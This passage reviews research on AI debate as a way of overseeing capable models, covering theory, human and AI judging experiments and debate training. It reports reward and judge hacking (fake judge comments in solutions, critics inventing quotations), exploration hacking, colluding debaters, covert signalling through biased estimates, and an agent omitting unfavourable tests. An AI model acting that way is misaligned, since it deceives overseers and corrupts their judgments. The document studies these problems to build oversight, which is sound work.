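Li and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is defined for a liar who chooses at random which claims to lie about, always tells enough lies to change the conclusion, and keeps the highest chance of any claim being false as low as possible. If that chance is 1 in 4, ρ is 4. By a standard theorem about such games, Bob can always choose a claim at random in a way that gives him at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. If a conclusion needs the support of a majority of papers, ρ is about 4 when two thirds support it and 50 when 50 of 99 do.

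In the full protocol, Alice splits her answer into claims, and Bob calculates ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a claim at random and Alice splits that one too. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim. If Alice's original answer was false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another false claim, so a single debate has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of catching her.

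With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, ρ^d is 64. If every claim splits into 99 others, an exhaustive search would have to check 99³ = 970,299 final claims. A single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, but about 300 debates would catch it 99 percent of the time. Each debate would end with one question to a person.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the answers to her own claims. Everyone also has to accept the rule that combines those answers, such as a majority of papers, and the protocol can't show that this is a good rule.

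### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with the same splits. To be right with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the human-judgment oracle, including any that Bob predicts for himself. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 90 percent reliability, they need at least 52 answers. The bound assumes that each final claim involves a different question and that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. It holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument in advance.

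This is because a liar can make so few of the claims false that a smaller set of questions would miss them too often. Unless Bob or the judge asks about a false claim, they get the same answers they would get if the argument were sound.

This bound treats human judgment as a black box, so that knowing how people answer one question gives no information about how they would answer another. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to relax this assumption to make further progress. Chen and colleagues' method avoids the bound when the oracle's answers follow a certain kind of algebraic pattern, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgments to follow one. A looser pattern seems more realistic. For instance, if people reject one paper because of a faulty data set, they will probably reject other papers that use it, and a protocol that used this information might need fewer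 questions.

### Which arguments are stable enough?

Arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence are often stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug indicate that it works, most will still do so after a few turn out to be flawed. Engineers can sometimes make an argument stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supports a large software change with many overlapping tests, so that the case for the change doesn't depend on any one test.

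In a chain of deduction, by contrast, every step has to be right, so if a conclusion depends on n steps, ρ is n. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of 2, but a chain of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of halving, and these multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the debaters do no less work than if they checked every step.

Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject such arguments when the steps depend on human judgment. If people judge each step correctly 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they have only about a 60 percent chance of judging all the steps in a 50-step argument correctly. But some true conclusions may be supported only by such arguments, and an AI system that reached one of these conclusions would be unable to defend it.

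For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean and leave only the less precise claims to debate. Legal contracts are also unstable, since companies have lost millions over a misplaced comma, but doubly-efficient debate can handle them because an AI system can read every clause. The hardest arguments to judge are both too long to write out and vulnerable to a single error. One example is an argument that no possible input will make a certain program leak its users' data. There are too many inputs to list, and a single bad one makes the claim false. Without a proof to settle the question, an honest debater who suspects that a bad input exists may have no way to find it.

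## Do debates lead judges and trained models to correct answers?

The theorems about debate show what an honest debater could achieve if the judge rules correctly on the last step. They don't show how often real judges pick the right side, or whether a model trained on their verdicts gives better answers. Researchers test both using questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't.

### Stories the judge hadn't read

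Most of the experiments between 2022 and 2024 used reading comprehension. Julian Michael describes the usual design in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who hasn't read it has to choose between two answers to a question about it. Each debater argues for one answer and can show the judge certified quotes from the story. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

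Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50 percent. This setup imitates a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model gets as much reward for a convincing wrong answer as for a right one.

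*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters were strong humans, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could also help judges, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

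Consultancy did worse partly because a lone expert can hide evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges made many of their mistakes in Michael's human consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that the first debater left out.

That advantage depends on the debaters having a hidden passage to quote. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran debates on nine sets of questions, only three of which came with a text that the judge couldn't see. The others covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of question. But when there was no hidden text, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. When there was one, judges did best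 if the researchers let them read it.

Much of debate's early success therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. That is useful, but people who supervise a very capable AI system may have all the evidence and still not follow its reasoning. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, although in theory longer debates let a judge decide harder questions. These debaters were following a prompt and had not been trained to use the extra rounds.

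Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time may also make debate look better than it is, since a real AI system would usually argue for its own answer. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose, it picked the right answer to 88 percent of the questions about a text hidden from the judges. But the judges were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. That is probably better for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one only slows learning.

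### People who already had opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which people are more likely to have strong opinions about than a story they haven't read. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies, judges said whether the claim was true. The table shows how often they were right.

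| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points. Consultancy raised the sceptics' scores a little and lowered the others'. The difference between the sceptics' final scores under the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

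The consultancy results arose because judges mostly believed what the consultant told them. Rahman and colleagues' figures work out to 84 percent accuracy when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Only half of the judges who started with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued against it.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8 percent of debates correctly, about the same as people. This rose to 78.5 percent when the researchers gave both GPT-4o and the debaters a particular participant's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the study doesn't show how debate affects people's views of the climate.

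*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers chose little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about them, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each participant saw only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier debates how the debaters argued.

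Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate result is good evidence that reading both sides made people more accurate, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, and with fewer than a hundred people in each, that gap could easily be due to chance.

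A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time is not much better than a coin toss, but people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In the debates, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, so a supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the others for further review.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions, but their experiment does not establish this. People read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, but the p-value was 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, so the increase could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues point out that people did about as well on related questions as on the question they had read about. However,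 the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better.

### Several judges

The largest improvement came from combining people's verdicts. Carro and colleagues sorted the individual verdicts they had already collected into small groups and counted each group's votes. When each person's vote counted in proportion to their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after them. Simple majority voting gave a similar rise, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

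Simple probability explains much of this. If three judges are each right 61 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 66 percent of the time. If each is right a little less than half the time, as these participants were before the debates, a majority does slightly worse than a single judge. Voting magnifies whichever way most people lean, so it made the debates' benefit look larger and would also magnify the harm from a debate that misled most of its readers.

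Discussing the debate afterward did not help. Groups of people who talked for three to ten minutes went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. People who talked with two AI models gained about three points, which could be chance.

Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues prompted some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for judges in the majority. In panels that didn't have to agree, minority judges gave up their answer 26 percent of the time when they were right and 18 percent of the time when they were wrong.

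Mixing models and giving them different personal backgrounds reversed this pattern. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. Adding judges without adding variety made no clear difference, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. These results are preliminary, and some of the changes may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions, since the prompts told the judges both to speak from an assigned belief and to revise it if they met strong reasons.

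### When a critic helps an AI judge

Carro and colleagues also tested single AI judges without giving them any beliefs. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to identify what determines whether debate helps. In their experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic, which is the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model that can see the whole problem and solution then judges whether the solution is right. For comparison, they used consultancies in which the proposer defends its own solution, so no model had to argue for an assigned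 answer.

They scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most of the solutions are right. The table shows how much the critic added to the judges' scores.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
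|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance. In every pair the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems, so a stronger debater was not enough to make debate help. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked much less of the work when there was a critic, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony.

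Where debate helped, the main effect was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement.

The experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten account that adds a maths task, says more simply that debate helps when the judge's abilities are above some threshold. Developers can test a critic and judge in advance on problems with known answers, but for work that no person can check, they would have to assume that the result carries over.

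### Training on a judge's verdicts

None of these experiments trained the models, but the original proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts. Training gives a model thousands of chances to learn which arguments a judge will accept, including wrong ones. Winning by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

Models trained without debate can readily learn to give wrong answers that a judge accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when an AI judge accepted their answers. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. In one accepted solution, from a run with a stronger judge, the model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures,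 but gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang found that models fooled a judge less thoroughly if the judge was good at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. Two comparisons planned in advance went against the common assumption that what matters is how far the judge lags behind the model. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the explanations with confidence, and only one of the judges was smaller than the model it judged.

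Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had already trained debaters on the hidden-story questions, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges became more accurate as a result. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, though, so training could improve how the models argued but not which answers they chose.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a US school maths competition. One round went like this:

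1. The model, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and rules on whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge never changes.

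When training with debate, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure progress. They compared debate with training on the same judge without Bob, and with training directly on the true answers. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without Bob, 74.7 percent with him and 77.3 percent with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge without Bob and training on the true answers.

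What happened after the peak matters more than the two-point improvement. Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. With Bob in the game, these tricks did not appear, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held close to its peak.

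That is a practical advantage, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. Such a developer could reach the 72.6 percent only by luck. But some of the stability may come from slower learning, which would delay judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and they used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

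### The critic cheats too

Bob's word limit was essential. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favored longer critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

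Even with the limit, Bob still quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that Alice had made a catastrophic error, though he also pointed out real gaps in her reasoning. In some runs he was told to confirm correct solutions, and in others he was told to attack. He ended up behaving the same way in both because his reward depended only on Alice losing.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by this, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case he can whether or not his client is guilty. On this view, Bob is even allowed to lie, as long as Alice learns to write solutions that survive his attacks. They do worry that a critic can't always explain a subtle mistake in 100 words, so a word limit that stops the tricks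 may also hide some real errors from the judge.

Another test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Either the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or the judge seldom changed its verdict.

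With a weaker judge, which had to rule in fewer than fifty words and without reasoning first, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but it kept the weaker judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy nearly back to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, in which the judge hacking grew worse. Their proposer also became more accurate at maths, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections to solutions, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Kenton and colleagues point to several differences between the experiments. Wells's team used easier problems, and before training began their model could already solve most of them and judge solutions well. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited how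 long their model could reason before answering. The model Kenton's team used was more capable and still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

The two results are more alike than they seem, since in both the proposer improved and the critic learned to exaggerate. Kenton's team contained the exaggeration with short word limits, and it is hard to know how much of the remaining difference comes from the harder problems. The critic's way of hacking the judge may also do less damage to the answers. If the judge rejects many correct solutions, the proposer still does best by writing the most convincing solution it can, but if the judge accepts wrong solutions, training pushes the proposer to produce them.

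It is not yet clear that the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then choosing the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this drop, and choosing the most effective critiques as well made no clear difference. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that a critic that stayed fixed during training was no better than no critic. A fixed critic may be enough at first but fail once the proposer has learned its weaknesses. Picking the best of 50 samples can't test this, because it can't find tricks that the original model wouldn't already produce.

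### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate. It would then work in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and send back something like a research paper. The argument depends on four claims:

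1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The maths experiment gives some evidence on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other, and found little further change after about 40 percent of training. This suggests that the players had stopped improving, but not that they had found the best way to play. A model could also hold back on purpose, by never trying certain arguments so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. In some runs, Kenton's team told Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, but a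 written instruction is much easier to train away than a hidden motive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge.

Most of the experiments bear on the second claim. Human judges were right around 58 percent of the time in one study and 70 percent in the other. This counts against the claim less than it seems to, because those judges ruled on whole questions, while in the safety case people judge only the last, narrow point of a debate. Buhl and colleagues also expect random mistakes to cancel out over a long training run. Systematic mistakes would not cancel out, and in the training experiments models found them quickly. None of the debates split a long argument into smaller and smaller parts, so they did not test whether obfuscated arguments would defeat an honest debater in practice.

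To support the third claim, developers would keep running debates about the agent's answers and training it while it is in use. In the maths experiment, accuracy held up as training continued, whereas without a critic more training made the model worse. This is encouraging, but nobody has tested the approach on a system in real use, where the questions change and no one knows the answers.

Experiments on accuracy can't establish the fourth claim, because it depends on what the agent can do. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error could be as harmful as possible, but argue that a few errors in an isolated data centre still couldn't cause a disaster. They also limit the agent to questions that involve no value judgments, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases about such questions.

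## Who should judge when a question calls for human judgment?

In debate, a person judges the last step, and the proofs assume that this judgment is correct, or at least correct on average. That assumption is safe when the step is whether 81 times 3 is 243, but much less safe when it is whether a flaw in an experiment is serious enough to disregard the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that experts may still disagree about such questions after a protocol has split a dispute into smaller parts. Splitting helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in AI safety research.

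### Errors that don't cancel out

Adding judges helps when their mistakes are independent. But if they are all wrong about the same cases, a majority vote does no better than a single judge. Training a model on their verdicts then rewards it for giving the answers they wrongly prefer.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that AI training depends on human judgments at every stage, yet researchers have hardly examined those judgments. They name five weak points: bias and sensitivity to context, conflicting values, limited attention, trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. A companion paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, gives examples from psychology. Adding an irrelevant third option can change which of the other two people prefer. People's estimates shift towards a number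 they heard earlier. People tend to stop searching once they find an option that seems good enough. A debater trained to win could learn to exploit these habits, for instance by opening with an extreme figure.

Voudouris and colleagues propose a research programme that would use the cognitive and social sciences to study the five weak points. Four of the five authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose own research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, is more specific about remedies. It suggests testing whether it helps to give confident judges more weight, pool several people's ratings, let them discuss a case, give them more time, let them question the model, or provide AI assistants. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, confident people were right more often, but groups that discussed a debate afterwards did not become more accurate. People with AI assistants may ignore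 good advice or follow bad advice. None of these remedies does much about a bias that everyone shares, because people can all confidently make the same mistake.

### Three judges and two premises

A panel can also contradict itself even when none of its judges does. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, he broke it if the contract forbade a certain action and he performed that action.

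| | The contract forbade the action | He performed it | He broke the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the formal study of such cases to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who called this one the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to groups of any kind and called the general version the discursive dilemma. A single judge never has this problem, and Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, takes this as a reason to doubt that courts with several judges are wiser.

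Pettit and Christian List then proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting, a result that *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) credits with founding the field. They considered rules for combining judgments that accept any consistent views the members may hold, count every member equally, and treat every proposition in the same way. When the propositions include two premises and their conjunction, no such rule always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

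The dilemma matters for debate because debate breaks conclusions into premises. If Alice argued before this panel that the defendant broke the contract, Bob would have to attack one of her two premises. Two of the three judges would side with Alice on either premise, so she would win even though two of the three think her conclusion is false.

This result isn't obviously wrong. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70 percent of the time, independently. If both premises are true, a panel that votes on the premises reaches the right conclusion 61 percent of the time, and one that votes on the conclusion does so 49 percent of the time. If one premise is false, voting on the premises gives the right answer 83 percent of the time and voting on the conclusion 89 percent. Someone who mainly wants to avoid approving a dangerous system should therefore prefer a vote on the conclusion, even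 though it rejects more safe systems.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) uses a panel of economic forecasters to show that numerical estimates have the same problem. An example closer to AI oversight would be three experts who estimate the chance that a model attempts sabotage and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The first expert estimates 10 and 50 percent, the second 50 and 10 percent, and the third 50 percent for each. Multiplying each expert's two estimates puts the chance of successful sabotage at 5, 5 and 25 percent. The panel's median for successful sabotage is 5 percent, but its medians for an attempt and for an attempt's success are both 50 percent, which together imply 25 percent.

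Frequent disagreement can make even a good panel look unreliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more accurate but also makes disagreement more common. If each adviser is right 80 percent of the time, three of them disagree in 48 percent of cases and seven in 79 percent, although the majority of seven is right 97 percent of the time. A supervisor who investigated every split would mostly be reviewing correct verdicts.

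### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Those figures assume that judges make mistakes independently, but AI judges often don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared four AI judges that mark work, such as essays and chatbot replies, against written criteria. One, Jev, only returns a probability for each permitted answer. The other three are language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before answering. Judges with such different designs might be expected to make different mistakes.

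Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each of seven sets of graded work, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts, and 242 of them, or 96 percent, repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50 percent would have repeated it. The researchers estimated this baseline from how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and the same correct rating.

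The 96 percent covers only Jev's most confident errors, not a random sample, so it isn't a general rate at which AI judges share mistakes. An "error" here means a verdict that differed from the human raters' rounded average. The raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that had more than one rater, so some of the repeated answers may have been defensible. When Rao and Callison-Burch counted all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated them more often than the baseline predicted, by about 9 points on one set and 19 to 34 points on the others. The result was similar for Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type. On its most confident errors, 86.5 percent of verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with an expected 48 percent.

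The judges' errors are therefore correlated, which limits what a panel can add. Pooling the verdicts never produced a jury that was clearly more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often as the cheaper ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels that mixed different AI models gained from discussion, unlike the groups of people. Variety can help, but a developer has to measure whether the judges make mistakes on different questions.

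Majority voting is also weak when the task is to find faults, because a judge who notices something the others missed gets outvoted. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of different AI models looked for faults in written reasoning. Majority voting had the lowest share of false alarms among the faults it reported, but it caught only 38 to 63 percent of the real faults.

### When ten good papers share a flaw

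Some AI companies hope to use AI agents for much of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. People would then have to combine many results into one overall estimate of how likely it is that the new system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

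Part of the difficulty is that nobody can safely measure how a system behaves when it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. In most sciences, later work exposes bad judgments of this kind, but here researchers might discover the mistake only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

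An AI agent's errors may also be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An agent can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining the results is a problem even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 percent, and each paper's evidence is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if, after reading them, there is still a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is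 wrong and the papers are no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 5 percent. A reviewer who checked each paper separately could approve all ten without noticing that they depend on the same theory.

Debate doesn't yet deal with such dependence well. Prover-estimator debate can at least represent it, since Bob gives a probability for every combination of claims. But the bound on his work grows exponentially with the number of claims he has to consider together, and a safety assessment might rely on hundreds.

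The best reply comes from a reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong. People trust delegated work less than their own, so reviewers who know that AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight. They might count millions of AI-written papers as only thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, since people would stay close to their original opinions instead of becoming overconfident.

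This would work in the example if reviewers discounted heavily enough. If they counted each paper as only 1.2 to 1 evidence, they would put the chance of scheming at about 14 percent, which is more cautious than the correct figure. But agents can easily write more papers, and with a hundred at 1.2 to 1, the estimate falls to about one in 80 million. The real risk stays near 5 percent because there is still a 10 percent chance that the papers share a flaw. Reviewers therefore have to limit how much all the papers together can change their estimate, which requires some idea of what the papers have in common.

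Others think the transition will be gradual enough to manage. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that automated researchers will arrive through many small improvements, so developers can adapt their safeguards along the way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that much of alignment research looks like ordinary empirical science, which people evaluate fairly well. Both points are reasons to worry less about errors in individual papers, but small steps don't help if each assessment relies on the same mistaken theory.

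Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new, informative studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would measure how much the new studies had captured. People could check a few studies more carefully, and the studies would have fewer hidden connections between them. The shared theory could still be wrong, but it would be easier to find.

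### Winning honestly for another purpose

A judge can also reach the right verdict but leave with another belief that a debater wanted to plant. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues truthfully that it is, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. She wins, and the judge now suspects the maintenance crew, although nobody debated the crew's conduct and Bob, her opponent, had no reason to defend them.

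Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task objective, winning, from a latent objective, any other effect it pursues. They study doubly-efficient debate, where Bob can challenge any of Alice's probability estimates but the rules allow small errors. Alice knows the answer to a yes-or-no question outside the debate. She adds a small amount to each estimate if the answer is yes and subtracts it if the answer is no.

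In the most stable kind of computation, where small errors don't grow, she can shift every estimate by just under 1/2,400 with almost no effect on her chance of winning. The information this conveys grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, as long as the steps are uncertain. Conveying a large part of the answer would therefore take on the order of six million steps, so the method is useless in a short argument but possible in a very long computation. The model measures what someone could infer from the record, and doesn't show that a human judge would notice this information or believe it.

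To fix this, Holland and colleagues also let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a recent stretch of the debate. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so averaging can expose a constant push. The smallest push Bob can expose shrinks with the square root of the number of steps in the stretch, and 256 steps are enough to catch a push of 1/2,400. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while an Alice who pushes this hard wins less than 1 percent of the time. However, the judge has to check the whole stretch instead of one step.

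Alice could still use a smaller push, or presumably one that changes direction in a prearranged pattern. The remedy also doesn't help with the bridge example, because a debater who states only true facts about maintenance has made no errors to average. The judge would have to ask which relevant facts she left out, and Bob has a reason to supply them only if they help him win.

### One report, two ways to judge it

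The alternative to debate is arbitration, in which a single AI model reads the material and decides. Suppose an AI agent runs 20 tests of a new training method and reports that it makes models more honest, describing only the one test that showed a significant improvement. Even if the method did nothing, 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one such result. Someone asks whether the report is misleading.

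An arbitrator can read the report and all the logs, and it has less reason to exaggerate because it has no opponent to beat. But if it overlooks the missing tests, the person relying on it will probably never hear of them. If the arbitrator is a model closely related to the agent, it might overlook them for the same reason the agent left them out.

Bob wins the debate by finding faults, so he has a reason to search the logs. He points to the 19 unreported tests, and the judge can confirm that they exist. Alice replies that 12 of them used a broken version of the method, which the judge can also confirm. That leaves seven sound tests that found nothing. Whether omitting them makes the report misleading depends on how strongly it was worded, what its readers would assume, and how much they should have to work out for themselves. People who agree about all 20 tests can still disagree about whether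 the report is misleading, partly because they hold authors to different standards.

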